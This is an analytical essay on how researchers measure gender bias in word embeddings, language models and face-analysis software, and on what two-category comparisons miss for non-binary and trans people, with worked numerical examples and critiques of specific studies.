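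Only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way with all ten pairs on the two best-known types of measure, and fewer than 15% did on a third. On one measure, "surgeon" leaned male with she–he and female with woman–man. The form of a word also affected the results. With she–he, "surgeon" leaned male but "surgeons" leaned female. The results for the professions with gal–guy and Gal–Guy matched hardly more than they would by chance.

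Geometry explains much of this. Each pair defines its own line, and the cosine between two of these lines averaged 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. That is very close for an embedding, where the cosine between random differences averages zero. But if words pointed evenly in all directions, one word in three would still get opposite signs from two lines 60 degrees apart. When Zhang and colleagues replaced man–woman with king–queen, 91 of the 320 professions (28%) changed sign.

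The pairs may also disagree because they concern different aspects of gender. "She" and "he" mark linguistic gender, "mother" and "father" describe a family role, and "female" and "male" often refer to sex. Zhang and colleagues tested the pairs on traits from a 1974 psychological inventory, such as "compassionate" for women and "assertive" for men. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the inventory, mother–father scored 0.45 and woman–man only 0.07. The traits people expect of women may be more closely related to how writers describe mothers than to how they use the word "woman".

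Zhang and colleagues conclude that much of the measured "bias" comes from the method. They also challenge the analogy in the title of the 2016 paper. "Man" and "woman" are so similar in the embedding that swapping them barely changes the answer, so the program returns a word close to "computer programmer", in this case "homemaker". Given "man is to apple as woman is to", it returns "apples", which has nothing to do with gender.

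These findings count less against methods that combine many words. Bolukbasi and colleagues used ten pairs because individual pairs are unreliable, and the career test of Caliskan and colleagues averages over eight names on each side. Averaging reduces noise, but the result still depends on which words are in the list. *Sexism in the Judiciary* (2021) applied the same stability test to lists of attribute words. Its own lists passed, but lists often used in earlier research did not. A cautious researcher would therefore repeat an analysis with several lists and report how often the direction changes.

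### Words that are not counterparts

Some pairs differ in more than gender. "Bachelor" and "spinster" both mean an unmarried adult, but only "spinster" is an insult. Calado (2025), in *Some Myths About Bias*, takes this example from Devinney and colleagues, who add that there is no such thing as a spinster's degree. If "spinster" is closer than "bachelor" to unpleasant words, the score combines the effects of contempt for unmarried women and the different uses of the two words. Some researchers test for bias by exchanging all the gendered words in a text, and a program that did this mechanically would change "bachelor's degree" to "spinster's degree".

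Crowd workers can miss such mismatches. In the 2016 study, seven of ten accepted "mare" and "gelding" as an appropriate female–male pair, and none called it biased. A gelding is a castrated male horse, and the usual counterpart of a mare is a stallion.

All ten workers approved of the analogy "she is to ovarian cancer as he is to prostate cancer", and the team cites it as an association that its method rightly preserves. The two diseases are not close counterparts, since the ovaries correspond to the testicles. The analogy also links pronouns to organs, and the two do not always match, as in "he gave birth". The association is correct for most patients, and a medical search engine would be worse without it. But a system that used pronouns to decide which cancer to consider would fail the other patients, and a score for occupational stereotypes would not reveal this failure.

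Equalising a pair can also erase useful differences between its words. For example, "grandfather" can mean to exempt existing cases from a regulation, but "grandmother" has no such meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and offer a milder version of their procedure, which removed less of the bias.

### One line instead of two boxes

A graded scale from "very feminine" to "very masculine" removes the sharp boundary between the categories, so nobody has to be simply female or male. But nobody can become more feminine on it without becoming less masculine. The agender respondent who chose (0,0) on a graph with two axes would still have no position of their own on this scale.

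Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, use such a line to change how language models behave. They asked eight models which gender a sentence described and scored each answer by its probabilities:

disparity score = P(female words) − P(male words)

The female words include "she", "woman" and "feminine", and the male words are their counterparts. The researchers classed sentences that scored within 0.05 of zero as neutral. They computed a direction, called a steering vector, from the models' internal activity on female, male and neutral sentences. They could then subtract each new sentence's component along that direction while the model was running. This lowered the average size of the disparity score in every model, from 0.65 to 0.02 in the best case and from 0.63 to 0.37 in the worst.

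Like the WEAT, the score does not register anything outside the two categories. If a model gives "female" and "male" a probability of 0.45 each, the result is zero. If it gives them 0.02 each and "non-binary" 0.90, the result is also zero, and the sentence is counted as neutral. In one of their further tests, the models could choose a female, male or gender-neutral pronoun, but the team still scored bias as the probability of the female pronoun minus that of the male one. A model that always chose "they" would get the same score as one that chose "she" and "he" equally often and never chose "they".

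Cyberey and colleagues state at the outset that they assume a single dimension, and later concede that this oversimplifies gender and leaves out non-binary and fluid identities. Their success shows that the models contain a usable contrast between femininity and masculinity, but not that the models represent gender only in this way. The team selected its steering vector by how well it matched the disparity score, which already ran from male to female, so the procedure could not find a second dimension.

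The zero point on such a line also depends on the texts used to set it, so a word or sentence can count as neutral, feminine or masculine depending on that choice. When the researchers moved to new sentences, most of the sentences fell on the female side for one model, even where the model preferred a male pronoun. The researchers had to shift the zero by subtracting the average of a sample of the new sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues had a similar problem with the word "male", which fell on the female side of their gender direction. They guess that this is because writers mention maleness where it is unexpected, as in "male nurse".

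### A seven-point scale for people

Studies of human perception use the same kind of line. In *A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026), 1,060 American adults each held five three-minute text chats with a language model in October 2026. The model had a hidden instruction to present itself at a point on a scale from 0 (very masculine) through 3 (neither masculine nor feminine) to 6 (very feminine). Afterwards, participants rated their chat partner on the same seven-point scale and explained their ratings. They knew throughout that it was an AI.

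Ratings followed the instructions but stayed closer to the middle. Models instructed to be "neither" averaged 2.73, slightly on the masculine side. The researchers connect this with earlier findings that people tend to perceive chatbots as male, and with the idea that people treat masculinity as the norm. They caution that these models were explicitly instructed to be neither, so the figure does not show how people perceive a chatbot without that instruction.

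The average also doesn't show what participants meant. It would be 2.73 if 73% chose the midpoint and 27% chose "slightly masculine", and nearly the same if 45.5% chose "very feminine" and everyone else "very masculine". Individual midpoint ratings are ambiguous too. One participant chose the midpoint because both men and women can enjoy basketball, which means they were refusing to guess from a stereotype, not perceiving their partner as neutral. The scale had no option for a partner who seemed both masculine and feminine, so participants with that impression would also have had to choose "neither" or one of the sides.

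Fadaei and colleagues compared women's and men's ratings and found that women rated the models slightly more masculine in the middle of the range. They left 19 participants (15 non-binary, 3 genderfluid and 1 agender) out of this comparison because they thought it would be irresponsible to plot so few people next to 585 women and 450 men. This reason is statistically sound, since at five chats each, the 19 would have produced at most 95 ratings, or about 14 for each of the seven instructions. An average of 14 ratings can shift a good deal by chance.

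The sample matched the American population by sex, age and ethnicity, so the small number of non-binary participants was predictable. Comparing them with other participants would have required deliberately recruiting more of them, which the researchers recommend for future work. They did quote these participants' explanations. One non-binary participant gave a rating on the condition that the question was about men and women only, "ignoring Nonbinary or any alternate gender presentations". A rating from 0 to 6 could not have expressed this criticism of the scale itself.

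The researchers work from Butler's theory and write that human gender does not reduce to a numerical index, but they used one to make the instructions and ratings comparable. A single scale is reasonable for their question of whether people notice a change in masculine or feminine style. It would be poorly suited to testing whether people can recognise a style as non-binary, because raters cannot give that answer.

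### Calado's two myths

Calado thinks the problem lies in the habit of organising things into opposed pairs, not just in the choice of two genders. The paper bases this criticism on queer studies, a field of the humanities that examines how societies define gender and sexuality. Opposed pairs hide differences in power between their terms and exclude whatever fits neither, even though they seem balanced and complete. Calado argues that this habit has produced two myths about bias.

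The first myth is that bias is categorical, either present or absent. Calado distinguishes denigration, stereotyping and underrepresentation, and objects that tests like the WEAT reduce all three to one score. A link between women and motherhood, for example, may be a stereotype without being denigrating. A difference score does not register underrepresentation at all, as groups P and Q illustrate.

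Taken literally, the claim is wrong about the best-known measures. The WEAT gives a graded effect size, and DirectBias is all-or-nothing only when the researcher sets c to 0. Caliskan and colleagues also do not treat every association as harmful, since they include a preference for flowers over insects. A more defensible version of the claim is that a single number, however finely graded, cannot show which kind of bias it measures. This limitation is not specific to pairs, since a test of five genders that reported one overall score would share it, and ML-EAT reduces it while keeping two targets.

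The second myth is that bias is zero-sum, so researchers can cancel it by making women and men symmetrical. Calado's main example is the removal of the gender direction. In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg found that this mostly hides the bias. "Nurse" was no longer close to explicitly feminine words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", so a program could recover the stereotype from those neighbours. Calado adds that "delicate" may suggest subtlety or weakness, and that associating the word with women does harm only when people use the association to demean or control women.

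"Zero-sum" accurately describes movement along a single line, as when "nurse" in the invented example moved away from "she" and towards "he" in the same step. But the underlying similarities can rise together, as they would if Group P's names became as common as Group Q's. Calado's criticism therefore applies to the gender direction and the steering vector more than to embeddings themselves. Bolukbasi and colleagues also kept the difference between "mother" and "father" rather than trying to make all words symmetrical, and asked people which analogies were stereotypes and which were appropriate. But they assumed that an occupation should be equally close to "she" and "he", and Calado is right that equal distance does not guarantee fair treatment.

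Calado does not recommend abandoning pairs, but prefers methods that mix their terms. One such method adds phrases like "the pretty doctor" to training data, which combines a stereotypically feminine adjective with a stereotypically masculine job. The cited work on this technique aimed to make models more robust, so it offers little evidence that the technique would help anyone outside the two categories. Calado acknowledges that the paper does not explicitly consider non-binary identities. It explains why a score for women and men can mislead even about those two groups, but measuring bias against non-binary people still requires words, data and a score for them.

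## What a comparison of women and men measures, and what it misses

A comparison of women and men can be the right measure when people treat someone unfairly because they take that person for a woman or a man. A recruiter who interviews Ben and rejects Julia, whose CV is identical, is using two categories, and an auditor can detect this by using the same two. Dong and Wang offer one of the most careful defences of such comparisons, and they also hold that predicting a person's gender is always illegitimate.

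Gender imputation means predicting missing gender labels to measure disparities between groups. In the United States, the law often prevents financial institutions and some government agencies, including the tax service, from collecting data on people's sex or race, so nobody can compare women with men from their records alone. Regulators have faced the same problem with race. In 2013, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau imputed borrowers' race and detected disparities in car loans.

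### Validity and legitimacy

People may object to predicted gender because they think the labels are too inaccurate or confused to measure anything, which is a doubt about validity. Or they may think a computer has no business deciding anyone's gender, however accurate it is. Dong and Wang call this second objection a matter of legitimacy, or whether a prediction deserves authority over the person. They imagine an oppressive state whose algorithm may be valid, because it correctly picks out the people the state wants to mistreat, but has no legitimate authority over them.

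They give four examples from employment:

| | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Self-reported gender, to measure differences in pay | Self-reported gender, to measure discrimination by online recruiters |
| Illegitimate | Perceived gender imputed from online photos, to measure discrimination by online recruiters | Perceived gender imputed from online photos, to measure differences in pay |

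Using the self-reported data in the top right cell respects people's identities but doesn't fit the question, because an online recruiter reacts to a photo, not a survey answer.

Dong and Wang also borrow a distinction from Julia Serano, who wrote in 2007 about her experiences as a trans woman. Traditional sexism ranks men and masculinity above women and femininity. Oppositional sexism targets people who depart from gender norms, and includes homophobia and transphobia. A person can face both at once, as when someone dismisses a trans woman for breaking gender norms and for being feminine. Dong and Wang claim that imputed labels can validly measure traditional sexism. They think imputation is unsuitable for measuring oppositional sexism and contributes to it.

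Their argument for validity rests on three premises:

1. Much discrimination against women follows perceived gender rather than gender identity.
2. Most perceivers sort people into women and men.
3. Names, photographs and similar evidence can show how perceivers would sort someone.

If all three premises are true, imputed labels can reveal a disparity between people perceived as women and people perceived as men, even if some labels don't match the person's identity. Dong and Wang argue for the first and third premises and leave the second mostly implicit.

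### Discrimination that follows perception

Experiments with invented job applicants support the first premise well. Dong and Wang point to a method that Bertrand and Mullainathan introduced in 2004, in which researchers answer real job advertisements with CVs and vary the names. The applicants don't exist, so they have no gender identity. If employers reply more often to men's names than to women's, the cause must be something that employers infer from the names. Researchers still have to choose names that don't also suggest a different age or social class.

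The premise is weaker for harms that do not start with how a stranger perceives someone's gender. If doctors choose a dose that researchers tested only on male bodies, the harm depends on the patient's sex characteristics. If an official rejects a passport because of its gender marker, the harm comes from the gender recorded in the document.

The right aspect of gender is less clear for pay. Dong and Wang choose identity for a pay gap in their table, but an employer who underpays a woman usually acts on how he perceives her, and they list labour under social position in another table. Identity, perception and position coincide for most people, so measuring by any of them would give nearly the same gap. The word "invalid" in the bottom right cell therefore seems too strong. A bigger problem with photos from the internet may be that people who post them differ in job and age from people who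 don't.

### Two categories in the perceiver's mind

*The process of gendering*, by Martin and Slepian, reviews psychological evidence that bears on the second premise. It defines gendering as dividing people or things into male and female, and then ascribing degrees of masculinity and femininity to them. People gender shapes, numbers and sounds as well as one another, and they largely agree that a square is masculine and a circle is feminine.

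In one of the studies they review, participants saw the same picture of an androgynous face, which 54% categorised as male and 46% as female. On scales from 1 to 5, those who chose "male" rated the face on average 3.42 for masculinity and 2.38 for femininity, while those who chose "female" rated it 2.00 and 3.91. Those who chose "male" also guessed that the person was taller, by about five inches, and heavier, by about 26 pounds, than those who chose "female" did.

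The split between 54% and 46% is weaker support for the premise than it looks, because the published data have codes for only two answers, and none for "neither" or "I can't tell". The guesses about height and weight are more informative, since they suggest that choosing a category changes what people believe about a person. Martin and Slepian also cite studies in which people asked to imagine an object coming alive gave it a gender without prompting.

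These findings make the premise plausible for quick judgments by most people, but they also complicate an audit, because perceived gender depends on context. People tend to assume that a gender-neutral name belongs to a man if it follows a clearly female name, and to a woman if it follows a clearly male one. A recruiter might therefore take the same Taylor for a man or a woman depending on the previous CV, while an imputation program that uses only the name always assigns Taylor the same label. If the CVs arrive in random order, such differences should roughly cancel out over many applicants.

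A comparison of women and men can also miss discrimination based on degrees of masculinity and femininity. People tend to see gay men as feminine and lesbians as masculine. Suppose an employer looks down on femininity and rejects feminine men as well as women. An audit that labels people only as women or men counts those men among the men, so their rejections lower the men's success rate and narrow the gap. The employer would then look fairer than if it had rejected only women.

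Non-binary and genderfluid participants are more flexible in sorting gendered items, and people with a strong need for certainty view androgynous people more negatively. Martin and Slepian suspect that some of the bias against trans and non-binary people comes from difficulty in categorising them, and not only from ideology. People who penalise someone they cannot categorise are an exception to the second premise, and a comparison of women with men has no group in which to count the person they penalise.

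### Names and faces as evidence of perception

Whether the third premise holds depends on the evidence and on how the auditor uses it. Dong and Wang would study how recruiters read CVs by asking them which gender they perceive, instead of using birth records. The gender a name suggests also varies with place and language. "Juan" is a man's name in Spanish, but in Chinese names it is often the Roman spelling of a character common in women's names. Images contain misleading cues too. According to research that Dong and Wang cite, a photo's background colours can help a program predict gender even with the person removed from the picture.

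Some wrong labels do little damage to a comparison of groups. If a share *e* of each labelled group belongs in the other, and the errors have nothing to do with how well people fare, then:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − 2e)

If 5% of the labels in each group are wrong, a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 9. Random errors of this kind shrink a disparity but don't create one, so a gap that an auditor finds despite them is probably real.

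Forcing ambiguous names into two groups causes a larger and avoidable loss. Dong and Wang recommend working with a program's continuous scores instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that employers invite 30% of the applicants they take for men and 20% of those they take for women. There are three equally common names. Recruiters take the first for a woman's name 90% of the time, the second 60% and the third 10%. The invitation rates will be:

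- first name: 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 30% = 21%
- second name: 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 30% = 24%
- third name: 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 30% = 29%

A program that labels the first two names "female" and the third "male" would report invitation rates of 22.5% and 29%, a gap of 6.5 points. An auditor who kept the percentages would see the invitation rate fall by 1 point for every 10-point rise in the share of recruiters who perceive a woman. Over the full range from 0% to 100%, the rate falls by 10 points, which is the true gap. The method works only if the percentages are accurate and employers treat women with ambiguous names like other women.

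### A verdict built into the definition

Dong and Wang call a gender prediction illegitimate if it restricts people's capacity to determine their own gender, which includes having others recognise it. On this definition, any guess about another person's gender is illegitimate to some degree, because it comes from someone else. Their conclusion that all gender prediction is illegitimate follows almost directly from the definition. They say they chose it because many practices that exclude trans people are widely accepted, and they wanted a standard that did not depend on majority opinion.

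Readers with a different starting point need not accept the standard. On Byrne's view, whether someone is a woman is a biological fact, so the person has no special authority to determine it. Even those who accept self-determination may doubt that every prediction restricts it. Dong and Wang give three kinds of reason:

- The act of prediction can misgender people, and even a correct prediction presumes that others can read gender from the outside.
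- Prediction reinforces norms, such as the link between long hair and women.
- The labels usually leave out everyone who is neither a woman nor a man.

The first reason applies mainly to real individuals. The other two are largely claims about effects on society, which the paper supports with arguments and examples but no measurements. In one of its better examples, trans people use gender-prediction software to find out whether strangers would see them as the gender they are. A program's boundary between women and men stays fixed until the developer changes it, whereas people, on Butler's account, can gradually change one another's idea of what a woman looks like.

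If every prediction is illegitimate, a researcher cannot use legitimacy to decide whether to make one. Dong and Wang recognise this and compare self-determination to a right that others may infringe for a good enough reason, so an illegitimate prediction can still be permissible. In practice, the decision depends on the balance of harms and benefits, which a reader could also weigh without the definition.

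The definition matters even less to their claim about validity, which needs only the three premises. But the two questions are less separate than they appear in the table. Dong and Wang adopt several criteria of validity, and one of them, consequential validity, concerns the effects of using a measurement. If harm to trans people counts against a measurement's validity, an illegitimate measurement is to that extent less valid.

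Dong and Wang also warn that people who want to block action against discrimination can benefit if researchers declare all imputation invalid. Companies and political actors attacked the 2013 findings on car loans as statistically invalid. This risk is a reason to hope that imputation can be valid, but not evidence that it is. Researchers could get better evidence where people have reported their own gender, by comparing the disparity in those data with the disparity in imputed data, as Dong and Wang also recommend.

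### Three cases and the conditions for use

Dong and Wang apply their argument to three kinds of audit. The easiest to justify is the audit of AI-generated images. When users ask an image generator for a doctor or a manager, most of the people in the pictures look like men. An auditor who counts them cannot misgender anyone, because the people don't exist and the only gender they can have is the one viewers perceive. Dong and Wang's remaining worry is that the count still treats certain features as signs of gender. For a small sample, an auditor could ask human viewers what gender they perceive and let them answer "can't tell".

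Films are harder because the actors are real people. Some researchers have used face analysis to measure how long women and men appear on screen. Dong and Wang doubt that this is legitimate or valid, since an audience also hears voices and notices how characters address one another. One such program has an "androgynous" label, but applies it either when people of several genders are on screen or when its classification is uncertain. Dong and Wang suggest identifying the actors and looking up biographies or character descriptions. The choice matters when a man plays a woman, because the biography describes the actor, while the audience sees the character.

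The third case is guessing gender from names, for example to count how many research papers women write. Dong and Wang find no reason to consider this more legitimate when the people are real, since they cannot contest the guess and may never learn of it. The guess can still be valid if it stands for something narrow, such as the gender a recruiter would perceive from the written name. A study of bias in citation choices could therefore use names, because readers often know an author only by name, but a study of how many women write papers would need authors to report their own gender.

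Dong and Wang would allow imputation only under strict conditions:

- It brings a benefit that no other reasonable method could bring. Linking the records to self-reported data, for example, would be better.
- The auditor specifies a narrow aspect of gender and uses evidence suited to it. They consider facial measurements a poor choice because people also perceive gender from clothing, hair and make-up.
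- The auditor reports results for groups and draws no conclusions about individuals.

They add that measuring a disparity is not a benefit unless someone acts on the result. This condition is hard to apply in advance because an auditor seldom knows who will act on it.

### What two labels revealed about face analysis

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that labelled faces "male" or "female", using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Buolamwini and Gebru chose these countries so that the photographs would include many women and both dark and light skin. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale. Among the three programs, the highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

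"Gender Shades" used two genders because the programs it tested did, and called this view of gender "reductionist". It labelled politicians using their names, titles and photographs, and states that "female" and "male" refer to people perceived as women or men. A third category would not have changed the main finding, which was that the programs failed to recognise some darker-skinned women as women. But the finding did require dividing people by skin type as well as gender, because an average for all women would have hidden how badly the programs performed on darker-skinned women, the worst-served group.

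This result counts against the third premise when the evidence is a face. The programs failed to reproduce how people perceived the politicians, and their errors were not random. Suppose an auditor used such a program to study a company's ratings of job applicants, with 100 people in each of four groups. Darker-skinned women receive an average rating of 50, lighter-skinned women 70, and both groups of men 80. The true averages are 60 for women and 80 for men. If the program labels 35 of the darker-skinned women "male" and gets everyone else right, the averages become 62.1 and 75.5, and the measured gap is 13.4 points instead of 20. The audit would partly hide the company's treatment of darker-skinned women because the program had moved many of them into the men's group.

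A follow-up audit tested Amazon's program during 2018, again using two genders. VentureBeat reported that the program misclassified darker-skinned women as men 31% of the time, compared with 1.5% for Microsoft's. ITIF (2019), an American think tank for technology policy, accepted that some systems were less accurate for darker and female faces, but objected that the audit did not account for the programs' confidence scores. A customer who discarded low-confidence labels would see fewer errors. This is a fair point about the size of the problem for careful customers, but in an audit of disparities, discarding faces could remove more people from some groups than from others, and high-confidence labels can still be wrong.

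### What the same labels did to trans and non-binary people

*How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) tested programs from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft on 2,450 clear photographs from Instagram, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people used to describe their own gender. One program misclassified a woman with a ponytail and a leather jacket as a man, with 95% confidence.

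| Hashtag | Label counted as correct | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| #woman | Female | 98.3% |
| #man | Male | 97.6% |
| #transwoman | Female | 87.3% |
| #transman | Male | 70.5% |
| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | None available | 0% |

Someone who compared only the first two rows would find a difference of 0.7 percentage points and might conclude that the programs treated everyone about equally well. But the difference between #man and #transman was 27.1 points. Scheuerman and colleagues assigned the 0% rather than measuring it, because the programs had only two labels, neither of which could be correct for someone with a non-binary identity.

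The hashtags are imperfect categories. A trans man may use #man, and a person who uses #transwoman may also be non-binary. People who tag their photos #transman may differ from trans men who don't, perhaps because more of them are at an early stage of transition. So the 70.5% is not an estimate for all trans men.

The study compared the programs' labels with people's gender identity, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru compared them with perceived gender. If human viewers would also have taken some of the trans men for women, the label "female" may have matched those men's perceived gender while misgendering them. This supports Dong and Wang's separation of the two questions. To find out how often this happened, someone would have to show the same photographs to human viewers.

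The effect of mislabelling on a comparison of groups may be tiny even when the effect on individuals is not. If trans people make up 1% of each labelled group and 30% of their labels are wrong, these errors affect only 0.3% of all labels. By the earlier formula, a gap of 10 points would appear as 9.94. A statistician could ignore the difference, but 30% of the trans people in the data would have been misgendered. One person had written in capitals that their account was a non-binary zone and had asked others not to call them "girl" or "she", but every program labelled them "female".

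Some companies have since withdrawn such labels. Google removed labels such as "man" and "woman" from its image service in 2020. Microsoft stopped offering gender predictions to new customers of its face service on 21 June 2022, according to its *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. The company cited the risk that people could misuse predictions of sensitive attributes to stereotype others, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services.

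Amazon's documentation page for AWS programmers, *public class Gender*, describes predictions of male or female based on physical appearance. Amazon warns customers not to use them to determine gender identity, giving the example of a male actor in a wig whom the program might label female. It recommends them for group statistics, such as the percentages of women and men on a social media platform. This use is close to meeting Dong and Wang's conditions, but they also require a benefit that no other method could bring. A platform that can ask its users their gender would not meet that condition.

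### What language models associate with other genders

The comparison of women and men, which missed errors with faces, can also miss associations in language models that concern only other genders. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* tested 16 models on sentence openings such as "The person who has testosterone is". The openings covered ten sex characteristics, five typically male and five typically female. The researchers recorded how likely each model was to continue with each of seven terms: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit".

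The models are old by the standards of late 2026. They include GPT-2, whose training text ends in 2017, and versions of Llama and Mistral trained on text up to 2023. They also continue sentences, whereas modern chatbots are further trained to answer people. The results are therefore evidence of what models learn from text, but only indirect evidence of how current products behave.

In the largest Llama and Mistral models, the most likely term fitted the folk model for all ten characteristics. For example, it was "a man" for testosterone and "a woman" for a uterus. None of the other five terms was the most likely for any characteristic in any model. The researchers also scored how strongly each model favoured pairs that fit the folk model. Scores ranged from 0.42 for the smallest model to 3.22 for a large Mistral model. The rank correlation between score and model size was 0.89, where 1 would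 mean that every larger model had a higher score.

The printed formula for this score cannot be the one that produced those numbers. It adds the logarithms of the probabilities for matching pairs, subtracts those for non-matching pairs, and divides by the number of gender terms:

score = (sum of log P over matching pairs − sum of log P over non-matching pairs) ÷ 7

Of the 70 pairs, 10 match and 60 do not. Suppose a model gave every term the same probability, one in a billion, after every characteristic. This model has no preference, so its score should be 0. The natural logarithm of one in a billion is about −20.7, so the formula gives (10 × −20.7 + 60 × 20.7) ÷ 7, or about 148. A model that preferred the matching pairs would also score far above 3.22. The researchers probably compared the average for matching pairs with the average for non-matching pairs, which would give 0 in this example.

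Averaging also leaves the score dependent on how rare the terms are, because 50 of the 60 non-matching pairs involve the five rarer terms. Suppose a model ignored sex characteristics and always gave "a man" and "a woman" a probability of 1 in 1,000 each, and the other terms 1 in 100,000 each. Its averaged score would be 3.84, higher than the Mistral model's 3.22. The score therefore combines a link between sex and gender with the rarity of certain words, and the correlation with size could reflect either.

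Another measure in the same study avoids this by comparing how likely one term is in two sentences, for example "a man" after a mention of testosterone and after a mention of estrogen. Again, "a man" was usually more likely with male characteristics and "a woman" with female ones, and for men the pattern became more consistent in larger models. The link between sex and gender therefore does not depend on which of the two measures is used.

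It is less clear whether this link is a fault. On nearly any account of gender, most people with a prostate are men, so a model that links the two reflects a real pattern. A model without the link would be less accurate but no fairer. The researchers object that closely linking womanhood with the ability to conceive harms trans people and women who cannot or do not want to become pregnant. That harm depends on whether a model treats a common pattern as a rule. If a user says that he is a man and has a uterus, a good medical assistant should accept both facts and recommend the relevant screening. Each sentence in the test contained only one fact, so the test cannot show whether a model would do this.

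The appeal to accuracy is less convincing for the study's comparison of gender terms with unrelated nouns such as "windscreen" and "courthouse", because a person with testosterone can be genderfluid but these nouns don't describe people. One of Google's T5 models gave all five of the other gender terms a lower probability than the median for these nouns, and the large Mistral model did so for "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit". But "courthouse" is a more common word than "genderfluid", which raises its probability in any sentence. A better test of whether a model understands "genderfluid" would be to check whether the word is more likely after "The person is" than after "The building is".

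The last part of the study shows most clearly what a comparison of women and men can miss. The researchers gave the models sentences such as "The person who is nonbinary has" and measured the probability of 40 mental and 70 physical illnesses, each relative to the same sentence about a man. For trans and non-binary terms, these relative probabilities were generally higher for mental illnesses than for physical ones, though the difference was not statistically significant for every term in every model. The older models GPT-2 and RoBERTa showed a similar pattern for "a woman", but the T5, Llama and Mistral models did not. An auditor who tested those three families only on "a man" and "a woman" would have found no such bias.

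Part of this association may also be accurate, since surveys find higher rates of depression and anxiety among trans people, and much of the text about them concerns medical diagnosis. The researchers did not compare the associations with medical data, but some look like mistakes. Body dysmorphia, a preoccupation with imagined or minor flaws in one's appearance, was among the three most strongly associated illnesses eight times. Models may be confusing it with gender dysphoria, the distress some people feel when their body or social role does not match their gender. Even an association that is accurate on average could mislead a doctor. The researchers warn of diagnostic overshadowing, in which clinicians attribute physical symptoms to a patient's mental health and treat the actual illness too late.

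## Testing for bias with more than two genders

Researchers found the association between non-binary people and mental illness because they tested terms for more than two genders. Such a test involves choosing which groups to compare, what will represent each group, and how to summarise three or more results. Each choice can distort the finding, sometimes in the same way a two-gender test does.

### Which groups to compare

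The smallest change is to add one category, often labelled "other" on forms, for everyone who is neither a woman nor a man. This keeps those people out of the wrong group and makes their own group as large as possible. But an agender person, a genderfluid person and a hijra may have little in common except that the first two categories don't fit them, so an average of their experiences may describe none of them.

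An average score across all LGBTQ identities can hide differences between them. *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026) scored eight models on German sentences, counting any score above 50% as bias against the group. The average was 56.3% across all LGBTQ identities but 35.7% for non-binary people, so the overall average suggested a bias against non-binary people that most of the models did not show. The 35.7% average is also misleading, because German BERT scored 84.4% and a multilingual model of the same type scored 10.4%.

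Researchers can instead test several named identities, such as "genderqueer" and "genderfluid", separately. This needs more data, and sometimes there is nothing to compare the results with. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) checks a model's output against official American job statistics, which count only women and men. The statistics can show whether a model mentions too few women engineers, but they contain no figure for genderfluid engineers. The missing figures are a good reason to use two categories, but only when the test needs a real-world baseline. A test that checks whether a model treats groups equally can include any group.

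### Pronouns as a proxy

Many tests on text use pronouns to represent gender, with "they" or a neopronoun for non-binary people. But "they" is usually plural. In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) asked two language models to rewrite short texts. One text said of a new neighbour, "We've just met Mr. Jackson next door. They seem fine", and the rewritten version said the writer had met "the Jacksons". A program that searches for "they" to find non-binary people will make the opposite mistake and include groups such as families and committees.

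Pronouns do not prove a person's gender identity. Hossain, Dev and Singh (2023), in *MISGENDERED*, point out that someone who uses "she" may be non-binary, and that someone who uses "xe" may be a woman or a man. *Do They Understand Them?*, which updates their test, nevertheless includes a task that treats neopronouns as proof that someone is non-binary. The model is given "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often" and has to choose Alex's most likely identity from male, female and non-binary. Only "non-binary" counts as correct. That is a sensible guess, but the task has no "can't tell" option, so it rewards the inference that Hossain and colleagues warn against.

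A person's declared pronouns are good evidence of how they want others to refer to them. A test of whether a model follows that request can therefore use the pronouns directly, without assuming anything about the person's gender identity.

### Androgynous faces instead of a third gender

Researchers can also test for bias without listing genders, by comparing people who fit gender norms with people who don't. In *Assessing implicit attitudes about androgyny*, Atwood and Axt (2021) built an Implicit Association Test that paired the labels "Male/Female" and "Androgynous" with positive and negative words. More than 6,000 volunteers took part in six studies. In the first study, some participants sorted phrases such as "Gender Non-Conforming People", and others sorted photographs, in which the androgynous faces were composites of a woman's face and a man's. Participants associated "Male/Female"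 more strongly with positive words, with an effect size of 0.50 for photographs and 0.60 for phrases.

Because women and men share a key, this test cannot measure bias between them. It comes closer to measuring what Serano calls oppositional sexism, hostility towards people who depart from gender norms.

Atwood and Axt had to explain what "androgynous" meant, and participants who sorted photographs needed an extra practice round to learn which face belonged in which category. The effect size also depended heavily on the choice of pictures, falling to 0.12 in a second study that used new faces cropped to remove hair, ears and neck. The new faces were also similar in attractiveness, so the first result may partly have reflected a preference for better-looking faces.

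People with higher scores were less likely to support policies such as gender-neutral toilets, even after the researchers accounted for their stated attitudes. The scores did not predict behaviour, including whom participants accepted for an internship from 64 fictional applicants. Atwood and Axt also stress that nobody has to look androgynous to be non-binary. The test measures attitudes to an appearance that many non-binary people don't have.

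### Gaps between three groups

Comparing every pair of *k* groups takes k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 1 for two groups, 3 for three, 21 for seven, and 55 for the eleven sets of pronouns in some of the tests below. If a researcher accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each of those 55 comparisons, two or three will look significant on average even when the system treats all groups alike.

With more than two groups, the result also depends on the reference group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program recommends interviews for 40% of men, 50% of women and 60% of non-binary applicants, all equally qualified. The gaps in percentage points are:

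| Compared with | Men | Women | Non-binary people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men (40%) | – | +10 | +20 |
| Women (50%) | −10 | – | +10 |
| Non-binary people (60%) | −20 | −10 | – |

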